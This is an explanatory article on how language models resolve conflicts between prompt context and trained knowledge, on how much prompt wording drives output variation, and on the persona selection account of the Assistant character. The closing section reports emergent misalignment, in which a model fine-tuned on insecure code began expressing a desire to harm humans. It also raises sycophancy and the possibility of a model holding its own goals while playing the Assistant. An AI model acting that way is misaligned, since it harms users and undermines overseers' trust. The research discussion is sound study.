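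Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models, using questions on 122 topics and 600 contexts for each topic. Half of the entities were real and half invented. Contexts that mentioned the entity being asked about were nearly always more persuasive than those that didn't. In one model they studied closely, susceptibility was lower for entities that occurred often in the training data and for those with many connections in a database of facts. They illustrate this with the statement that Harry hugged Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. The training data contains a great deal about that pair, so the hug should affect the model's answer less than a hug between Susie and Alia would.

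The scores measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a context that makes a model more confident in its original answer can also score highly. Du's team checked whether contexts scored higher when the model switched to their answer than when it didn't. This was true for 59% of topics with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions.

### Why one team found stubborn models and another compliant ones

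Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts two well-known results. Longpre's models supposedly kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models followed the context about 96% of the time. (This is a different Xie from the one whose team proposed the Bayesian account.)

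Neither the 47% nor the 96% is typical of its study. Longpre and colleagues don't report an average of 47%, and their ratios vary widely. For their main model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. In one of Xie's tests, ChatGPT kept 3.7% of its answers, which matches the 96%, but GPT-4 kept 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 kept 15.8%.

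Even so, the gap is real, and it comes partly from how the researchers wrote the false passages. Swapping a name often leaves a text that makes little sense. One of Xie's examples says that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Xie's team then had ChatGPT write a passage for each false answer, with supporting details. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace. Models that had kept their original answers despite the swapped names mostly gave the false answers when shown these passages. The models and the set of questions were the same, so this is good evidence that coherence matters.

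The models' training also differed. Longpre's team fine-tuned theirs to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and the less often those passages contained the answer, the more the models later ignored the passages they were given. When the team added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on the same kind of questions for a model that received many passages at once during training. Jeripity Venkata attributes this low ratio to the amount of evidence in the context. Training could equally explain it, since the passages the model learned from usually contained the answer. Training therefore affects how much a model relies on its context, as well as what it would answer without one.

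Xie and colleagues also gave models two passages, one supporting the trained answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT then kept its answer 43% of the time, up from 3.7%, and GPT-4 kept its answer about 65% of the time. The paper calls this confirmation bias, the human tendency to prefer evidence for what one already thinks. However, most of ChatGPT's rise can be explained without such bias, because a model with no preference would keep its answer about half the time when half the evidence supports it. ChatGPT was slightly below that level, and only GPT-4 was clearly above it. GPT-4 kept up to 80% of its answers for the most popular entities, which again suggests that facts common in training are harder to override. The order of the passages mattered a great deal for some models. PaLM 2 kept 39% of its answers when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last.

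### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that results like these stop contradicting each other once researchers separate three situations. In the first, a model sees one document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the trained answer also competes with the document, for example because the model gave that answer earlier in the conversation, and how firmly training established the fact matters most. In the third, the task itself determines which source the model should follow, as when a user asks for an answer based only on a contract.

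To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about entities of varying popularity and wrote a one-sentence false answer for each. In the first test, five models from several companies were given only the false sentence followed by the question. In the second, the models first answered unaided and then received a message saying that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

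| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. A sentence of instructions could therefore reverse the outcome for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini on nearly every question. The weights still mattered in two ways. Post-training presumably accounts for much of the difference between GPT-5.5, which obeyed the instruction to ignore the document, and DeepSeek, which mostly didn't. The popularity of the fact also made a difference. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of the least popular items but only 71.0% of the most popular. (The paper's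 discussion mistakenly gives the first figure for well-known facts.)

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the high numbers in the first column. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without help. But in a variant where the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time when that answer had been right and 98.3% of the time when it had been wrong.

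The second regime doesn't test the document against the weights alone, because the model's earlier answer is also in the context. DeepSeek's low figure also makes it look more resistant to the document than it is, because it chose neither answer in a quarter of its replies.

Instructions don't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified the answer a model gave consistently, then told it to answer from its own knowledge with a distracting passage in the context. GPT-5.2, which they added to the study later, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its answer, 71.8% when the passage supported an implausible alternative, and 33.7% when the alternative was plausible. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party.

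Sun and colleagues' score measures whether the model kept to its earlier position. They chose questions with at least two acceptable answers and took their plausible passages from existing datasets of conflicting evidence, so this fall of 55.5 points doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 accepted falsehoods two-thirds of the time. The choice of questions and passages may explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the rival answer was a bare false sentence and the prompt warned of errors. But the two studies also used different models, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

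Sun's team also found that when the task was to use only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its trained answer. The contradiction hardly affected the models' ability to copy a sentence from the passage. Repeating the passage several times strengthened its influence, which helped when the task required using the passage and could hurt when it didn't.

Companies and researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and what the grader learned in training can affect the grade without anyone noticing. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check a response against a reference answer to the question of whether people can treat toothache at home. The reference answer was "yes", and the response agreed, accurately reporting a false passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o still marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

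### Do the regimes predict a new set of results?

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, September 2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. Most of their prompts contained a single false sentence about a capital city, followed by the question. These prompts fall in Jeripity Venkata's first regime, so context quality should matter most and the fact's popularity should matter little.

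The prediction about quality holds up well. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same false claim, the contextual answer became more common in every model, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. But some of this increase may be unrelated to coherence. In one Pythia model, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of contextual answers from 29% to 93%. Unrelated text did not have this effect consistently in other model families, and in some models it brought the trained answer back.

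The results on popularity do not fit together well. In 17 of the 31 models, frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to override, even though each model saw only one source. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Fouilhé's team suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, though their estimate of how often each country occurred could also be wrong. Jeripity Venkata also found one exception in which popularity mattered. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 94.7% of false sentences about the least popular entities and 72.0% of those about the most popular. A few of its refusals are easier to explain because the claim was implausible, as when the document named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

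The regimes also can't explain why models followed a bare false sentence so often in one study and so much less often in the other. On average, the 31 models gave the trained answer on 30% of prompts about capitals and 58% of those about official languages. Larger models gave it more often, which makes it more surprising that GPT-5.5 and Claude almost always followed the false sentence. Post-training might explain this, but in the September study it made Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely to give the trained answer and the instruction-tuned Ministral models 20.9 points more likely. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the result by up to 95 points. So the regimes help sort experiments and lead to some correct predictions, but finding out what a particular model will do still requires testing it.

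### Reversed labels and likely answers

A prompt can also contradict a habit instead of a fact. In a reversed-label experiment, the prompt gives examples in which favourable film reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", then asks the model to label a new review. A model that normally gets 90% right will still score 90% against the ordinary labels if it ignores the examples, but 10% if it follows them perfectly. Random labels are a weaker test because they contain no rule to learn, so the model can only keep its habit or label less accurately. Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models begin to follow reversed labels therefore shows more about whether a prompt can override training than the earlier finding that random labels do little harm to accuracy.

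Larger models are not always more flexible, though. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) asked models from the period of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to name the emotions in social media posts. They estimated each model's default answers by giving it examples with random labels, then gave it examples labelled by people. The answers it gave after seeing the human labels were still closer to its defaults than to those labels, and the pull toward the defaults was stronger in larger models. However, two sets of answers from one model tend to resemble each other anyway, and people disagree about emotions, so a handful of examples is weak evidence for any rule. Size may improve both what a model retains from training and its ability to learn from a prompt, in which case whether it follows the prompt would depend on how clearly the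 examples show the new rule.

Training can make a model fail even a task whose answer follows entirely from the prompt. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm", a word enciphered by moving each letter one place forward in the alphabet. The model worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l correctly, then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". When the researchers asked it to count a row of identical letters, it did well on multiples of ten, which are common in text, and scored zero on most other numbers.

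Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of such errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the letters favour "infidel" by 5 to 1, but the model initially assigns "infield" ten times the probability. Multiplying these odds leaves "infield" ahead by 2 to 1. If the model gave less weight to how common each word is, it would get the right answer from the same letters.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce that weight in two ways. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 49.2%, and on forming acronyms from 12.8% to 46.3%. On the cipher, accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 34.5%. The added instruction doesn't explain how to count, so at least part of that ability was already in the model's weights, and the ordinary prompt failed to bring it out.

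Retraining a single layer worked even better, reaching 72.3% on counting and over 99% on the other two tasks. The test answers never appeared as answers in the retraining data, so the model could not have memorised them. Retraining may still have taught it something about the tasks themselves. But the model improved much less at multiplication and at writing a given number of letters, two comparison tasks with no especially likely wrong answer, which is some evidence against this.

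### Where the model chooses

If a sentence in the prompt can switch a model between its sources, something inside the model must register the switch. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for it in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one with an instruction to ignore the context and the other with an instruction to use only the context. After the sentence about London, the right answer was "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second, and the model scored a point only if it got both right.

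They then copied the attention output at the last token from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 of 32 was enough to reverse the answer. The answers became readable only in later layers, around layer 24, so the middle layers seem to record which source to use before the model retrieves the answer from it. Fouilhé's team also found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

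The next step was to find the smallest part of the internal state that carries this choice. At layer 16, the model's state at the last token is a long vector h. Minder's team searched for a single direction in it, a vector u of length 1, and replaced only the part of h that lies along u:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^{\top} h)\,u + c\,u$$

The middle term removes h's component along u, and the last term replaces it with c, a number the researchers choose. For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), setting c to −6 gives (−6, 4). In the experiment, with no instruction in the prompt, setting c to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it use its trained answer.

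This gave the right answer both ways for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model read the instructions in words. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which never had the special training, and scored 73% there. It worked in the base model too, if the prompt contained ten examples. So fine-tuning probably didn't create the direction, although it helped the researchers find it. They found similar directions in models from Google and Mistral.

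Zhang and colleagues tried the same steering on their own tasks, expecting that steering the model towards the context would weaken its preference for common words and numbers. Accuracy instead fell from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms, and other settings made it worse. Minder's team had already noticed that their method works best when the model can copy the answer from the context. In the counting task, a row of 43 letters doesn't contain the number 43, so the model can't copy it. The steering direction seems to control whether the model uses a fact it learned in training or one stated in the prompt, and the preference for likely words needs a different remedy.

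Work on attention heads has a similar limit. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the most important heads into memory heads, which promote the answer learned in training, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. It proposed that the two kinds have mutually exclusive roles. If so, switching off one kind should reliably make the model give the answer the other kind promotes.

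Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can raise the probability of the prompt's answer in one case and lower it in another. They ranked the heads in Google's Gemma-2b by how much removing each one changed that probability when a single sentence contradicted what the model had learned about a capital city. For two of the top four heads, removal had the opposite effect when the contradiction came in a coherent passage. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. The head's weights were the same both times, but it received different vectors from earlier layers.

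Removing several heads at once was unreliable for the same reason. With a coherent false passage in the context, Gemma gave the trained answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better results by selecting heads whose effects stayed consistent across different kinds of conflict, and by running the model twice. They recorded those heads' outputs in the first run and added scaled copies in the second, so that changing one head could not distort the output recorded for the next. In most tests this almost completely restored the trained answer, even against a coherent passage.

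## How much of the variation in answers comes from the prompt

Tests of conflicting facts show whether a model's answer follows the prompt or the training on a single question. Some researchers instead estimate the overall effect of each. They give many prompts to several models, run each combination repeatedly and score the outputs. They then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the prompt, how much comes from the model, and how much remains when neither changes. Published estimates of the prompt's share range from about 4% to about half, mainly because the experiments varied different things.

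### Dividing up the variation

Suppose model A scores 10 on one prompt and 12 on another, while model B scores 20 and 22. The four scores average 16, and their variance, the average squared distance from 16, is 26. Model A averages 11 and model B averages 21, each 5 away from 16, so the difference between models contributes 5², or 25. The two prompts average 15 and 17, each 1 away from 16, so the difference between prompts contributes 1. The prompt's share of the variation is 1/26, or about 4%.

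Real data need two more terms, because a prompt may help one model more than another, and a model may score differently when it gets the same prompt again. The score of model m on prompt p in run r is then

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far model m usually is from that average, and β_p is how far prompt p usually is from it. The interaction term, (αβ)_mp, is any extra effect prompt p has on model m, and ε is the variation from run to run. Each source's share is the variance of its term divided by the total variance.

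### Uses for a plastic bottle

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied this equation to a standard creativity test, which asks for uses for an everyday object. The researchers wrote ten prompts about a plastic bottle. One was a plain request, and four made small changes to it, such as rewording it or adding spelling errors. The other five tried different strategies, such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Each of twelve models answered every prompt 100 times, which produced 12,000 responses. Software rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response and counted the ideas.

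| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The 10.83% is what the other three figures in its column leave over.)

In the same responses, the prompt's share of the variation was almost nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, because several prompts called for unusual ideas and none specified how many to give. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per response and Gemini 3 Pro about 14, but a prompt that specified exactly ten would presumably have removed most of that difference.

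Most of the prompts did little to increase originality either. The four small changes scored about the same as the plain request, and neither the example nor an instruction to think step by step helped significantly. The improvement came from three prompts: the creative persona, one that encouraged bold and weird ideas from many fields, and one that warned against generic ideas. Without those three, the 36% would probably have been much smaller. That figure measures the effect of asking for originality in these particular ways, so it is weak evidence of how much wording matters in general.

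Haase and colleagues give a narrow margin of error for this share, from 35.8% to 37.1%. They calculated it by resampling the repeated runs within each combination of model and prompt, so it accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of prompts and models. A study with ten other prompts could easily get a result far outside this range.

The interaction between model and prompt also matters to anyone choosing a prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models with the creative persona but fell as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. The persona raised the originality of some models greatly but that of Llama 3.3 only slightly, so its average effect is a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

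### "Model choice" is not "training data"

The 41% for model choice may reflect more than training data. The twelve models also differ in size, architecture and post-training, and Haase's team ran each at its provider's default settings, including the sampling temperature. The team points out that its design can't separate these causes. Two of the models were versions of Qwen 3 with 235 billion weights, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning version averaged 30 ideas per response, compared with 48 for the other, but its ideas were slightly more original. The two versions presumably share most of their pre-training data, so these differences probably come from later training and from the reasoning itself.

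The figure also leaves out much of what training does. All twelve models learned in training to write English and to know what a plastic bottle is. None of them could have answered without this knowledge, but it adds nothing to any of the shares because it doesn't vary between the models. Training also determines how a model responds to a prompt, as Wang and colleagues showed when they made "Think duck duck goose" work as well as "Think step by step". So part of the variation attributed to the prompt or the interaction in the equation also depends on training.

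### Changes that keep the meaning

Asking for weird ideas instead of just ideas changes the request. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied prompt changes that leave the request the same. They took questions from eight existing tests and added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant personas, or paraphrased them. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

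The figures come from analysing each model separately, so they don't include a share for model choice. They measure variation in whether an answer is right. Some of this variation arises because some questions are harder than others, and the rest because a model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. If a model is right on a fraction q of a question's wordings, the variance for that question is q(1 − q). The average of this variance over all questions is the prompt's contribution.

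Wording accounted for about half of the variance in answers from most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because each wording was run only once, so they include chance differences between runs as well as the effect of wording.

Wording can also account for half of the variance when the total variance is small. If a model answers nine out of ten questions correctly in every wording, and the tenth correctly in half of its wordings, it is right 95% of the time, and the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Wording contributes 0.5 × 0.5 for one question in ten, or 0.025, which is 53% of the total. A weaker model might always be right on five questions, always wrong on four, and right in half of the wordings of the last. Wording still affects only one question and contributes 0.025, but the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45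 = 0.2475, so its share is only 10%. Romanou and colleagues explain the large prompt share on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, in a similar way. They say models now know most of the material, so wording accounts for much of the remaining difference between them.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared the effect of a question with the effect of the wording around it. They put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates (fixed wording with a gap for the question) and recorded the score that each of eleven models gave to the next token. In nine of the models, the template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did.

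This doesn't mean that rewording a question changes the answer more than asking a different question does. Liu and Chu analysed scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a template that raised every token's score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged but still count as a large effect in their analysis. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and mostly old. The only two exceptions to the result were the smaller versions of GPT-2, from 2019.

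Their work is more useful for explaining how sensitivity arises. They followed the internal vectors that Llama 3.2 computed for pairs of templates with the same meaning. The distance between the vectors grew from almost nothing to about 70 in later layers, though one might expect it to shrink as the model extracts the shared meaning. Forcing the two vectors to be equal at one layer made the model less sensitive to the wording. Typos separated the vectors more than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. This fits Brittlebench, where misspellings and altered spacing did more damage than paraphrases in every model.

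Opinions are harder to study because there is no right answer to score. In August, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, on matters such as trust, abortion and national pride. They wrote 30 system prompts in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, which described the respondent as, for example, an average human being or a typical person. They also ran one of these prompts ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question they calculated

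$$\frac{s_{\text{runs}} + s_{\text{prompts}}}{s_{\text{models}}}$$

where each s is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance. Above 1, rerunning and rewording together change a model's answer by more than models typically differ from one another. This was true of 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question with usable answers.

The ratio is the sum of the standard deviations for runs and prompts, divided by the standard deviation for models. It isn't a share of variance, and it makes the noise look fairly large. If runs and prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.6 and models have 1, the ratio is 1.2. Adding the variances and taking the square root, as is usual for independent sources, would give 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the stricter version.

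Nguyen and Ahmad's results give reason for caution about placing models on a map of national cultures. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between some countries, though it moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.1. Nguyen and Ahmad also question an earlier explanation, that models give Western-sounding answers because of the make-up of their training data. Three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text landed in the same half of the map as the American models. But the questions were all in English, so this result is weak evidence against that explanation.

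### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

Brittlebench gives the best comparison. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each figure uses the most harmful change of its kind, so typical losses are smaller. The last column also includes stray characters around the prompt and irrelevant text added to it.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Paraphrases | Average of all four kinds |
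|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Newer and larger models did somewhat better on average, but not consistently. Llama 3.3's performance dropped less than that of the older Llama 3.1 of the same size because stray characters and irrelevant additions affected it less, although typos and similar changes affected it slightly more. When the question was only paraphrased, GPT-5's performance dropped more than that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

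Romanou's team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. But reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, it lost 2.38 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.79 without. Nguyen and Ahmad found a similar irregularity in opinions, where GPT-4o was much less consistent than the smaller GPT-4o-mini under the same procedure. They suspect that GPT-4o varies its wording more and that their software may have counted the variations as different answers, but they haven't tested this.

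A few typos in the prompt could still lower the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by several points. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

### The same prompt twice

Answers vary even between runs of the same prompt on the same model, and researchers who use one run per prompt can mistake this variation for an effect of wording. Its size depends on what they measure. Haase's originality score averages many ideas, so unusually high and low scores partly cancel out, which may be one reason repeated runs explained only 10.56% of the variation in it.

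Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 models on six tasks, 30 times each, and attributed 0.6% of the variation to differences between runs. That figure covers only cases where a model did better or worse across a whole task on one run than on another. A further 26.7% remained unexplained after they accounted for how each model usually did on each question. Most of that is probably the same model getting the same question right on one run and wrong on another. Run-to-run variation could therefore be under 1% of the total or about a quarter, depending on whether those changes are counted.

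Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7 in the cases they checked. Sampling is the obvious cause of variation, but setting the temperature to zero should eliminate sampling, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Some of the cases used procedures with their own randomness, such as searching through several possible solutions.

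A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the engineer Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

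The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

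A server handles requests from many users in batches. The fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. No text passes from one user's request to another's, but the number of other requests can change the last digits of a token's score. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, it can change which one scores highest and therefore the rest of the response.

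He's team at Thinking Machines found that the same multiplication on the same graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. For the computation that produces an answer, they therefore reject the common explanation that responses vary because these chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When they rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model.

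### Why the share is not a constant

The prompt's share of the variation depends on which prompts a researcher tests. In the earlier example, model A scored 10 and 12 on two prompts, and model B scored 20 and 22. If A scores 40 and B scores 50 on a third prompt, a researcher who tests only the first and third prompts finds prompt averages of 15 and 45, each 15 away from the overall average of 30. The prompts now contribute 225 to the variance and the models still contribute 25, so the prompt's share is 90% instead of 4%, even though both models respond to every prompt exactly as before.

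The general argument comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) objected to how people used heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. He called the method "a local analysis" because its result depends on which genes and environments are present in the population. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely when the environment changes. Similarly, a prompt share near zero shows that the tested prompts had similar effects, but an untested prompt could still change the answers completely.

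Lewontin also argued that a single result can't be divided between causes that act together. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't tell us how much of the wall each man built. Likewise, we can't divide a language model's answer between its weights and its context.

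Interactions can make the shares still more misleading. Suppose model A scores 30 on both of two prompts, while model B scores 10 on one and 50 on the other. Both models average 30, so the model's share of the variance is zero, even though switching models changes the score by 20 points on either prompt. Removing model A eliminates all differences between models but raises the total variance from 200 to 400. Lewontin proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent here is a table of scores for every model and prompt, which contains more information than any set of percentages calculated from it.

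The percentages also don't show which way a prompt shifts the answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same pairs of sentences with prompts that emphasised agreement, contradiction or uncertainty between the two sentences. They argue that researchers should record which judgment a prompt favours as well as how much it changes the results.

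Defenders of heritability accept part of this criticism. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, agrees that nobody can say how many of a person's 70 kilograms are due to genes. But he argues that the share of variation due to genes in a population can still be evidence of cause and effect, even though it applies only to the population and conditions studied. His argument assumes that genes and environments are uncorrelated and don't interact strongly, which is often doubtful for people. In experiments on language models, researchers can easily avoid a correlation between model and prompt by giving every prompt to every model, though the two may still interact. Outside the laboratory, people learn which prompts suit the model they use, which makes the two influences harder to separate.

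The prompt's share of the variation is therefore useful when the tested prompts match the ones people will use. *Diversity and its causes*, an essay on Lewontin's work, describes a choice between treating all environments as equally common, picking them to suit the researcher, and using those a population actually encounters. If all three prompts are equally common, the prompt's share for models A and B is 88%. If 49% of users write the first prompt, 49% the second and 2% the third, it is 41%. A company deciding whether to improve its prompts or change its model would need a sample of its own users' requests, weighted by how often they occur, to know which figure applies.

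In Haase's study, repeated runs explained 33.70% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the prompt explained only 4.22%. For someone who wants more ideas about plastic bottles and has only the study's ten prompts, sending the same prompt again is therefore likely to change the number about as much as switching to another of the ten.

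## Whether a trained character holds when the prompt changes

In Haase's experiment, the creative persona had each model write as a character with recognisable traits instead of as the helpful assistant its developer had trained. A model can also drift away from that assistant during a long conversation without anyone asking it to. This happens less easily when post-training has fixed a character more firmly in the weights.

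### Many characters and one default

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the simulator view in 2022, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave a related account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A pre-trained model has learned to continue text by and about many people. Representing what speakers want, what they know and how they write helps it predict the next line of a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum. On the simulator view, the model can write as any of these speakers, depending on the context, but isn't itself one of them. This view treats characters much as Xie's Bayesian account treats kinds of document.

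Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A prompt can do this too, though more roughly. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training improves this character and makes it the default, so the sample conversations are no longer needed.

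The best evidence for this account comes from fine-tuning experiments with odd side effects. A model that researchers had trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code also began to express a desire to harm humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain both by asking what sort of character would give the trained response. If x is the request, y the response and k a character, then training on the pair should shift the probabilities of the characters roughly as Bayes' rule would:

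$$p(k \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, k)\; p(k)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a careful programmer a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%, and that the careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. One insecure answer raises the malicious programmer's probability to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the request in the training example openly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, a careful programmer would write it too, so the answer is no longer evidence for the malicious one. Researchers have trained models on examples like this, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. The responses were the same as in the training data without the open request, so the difference in outcome came from the prompts.

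The behavioural evidence is weaker. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have little reason to reward such claims, and the claims make sense if the Assistant is built out of human characters. But a model that merely repeated common phrases would also write "our ancestors".

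Evidence from inside the models suggests that prompting and training change a model's character partly through the same internal representations. Researchers can break a model's internal vectors down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found directions for traits such as sycophancy, and both system prompts and training data shifted a model along them. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may detect these reused features more easily than ones that post-training created, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

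The researchers doubt that their account is complete because they are unsure where goals come from. The possibilities range from only the characters having goals to the model having its own goals and merely playing the Assistant. Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, so the Assistant appeared only in the kind of context where training had put it.

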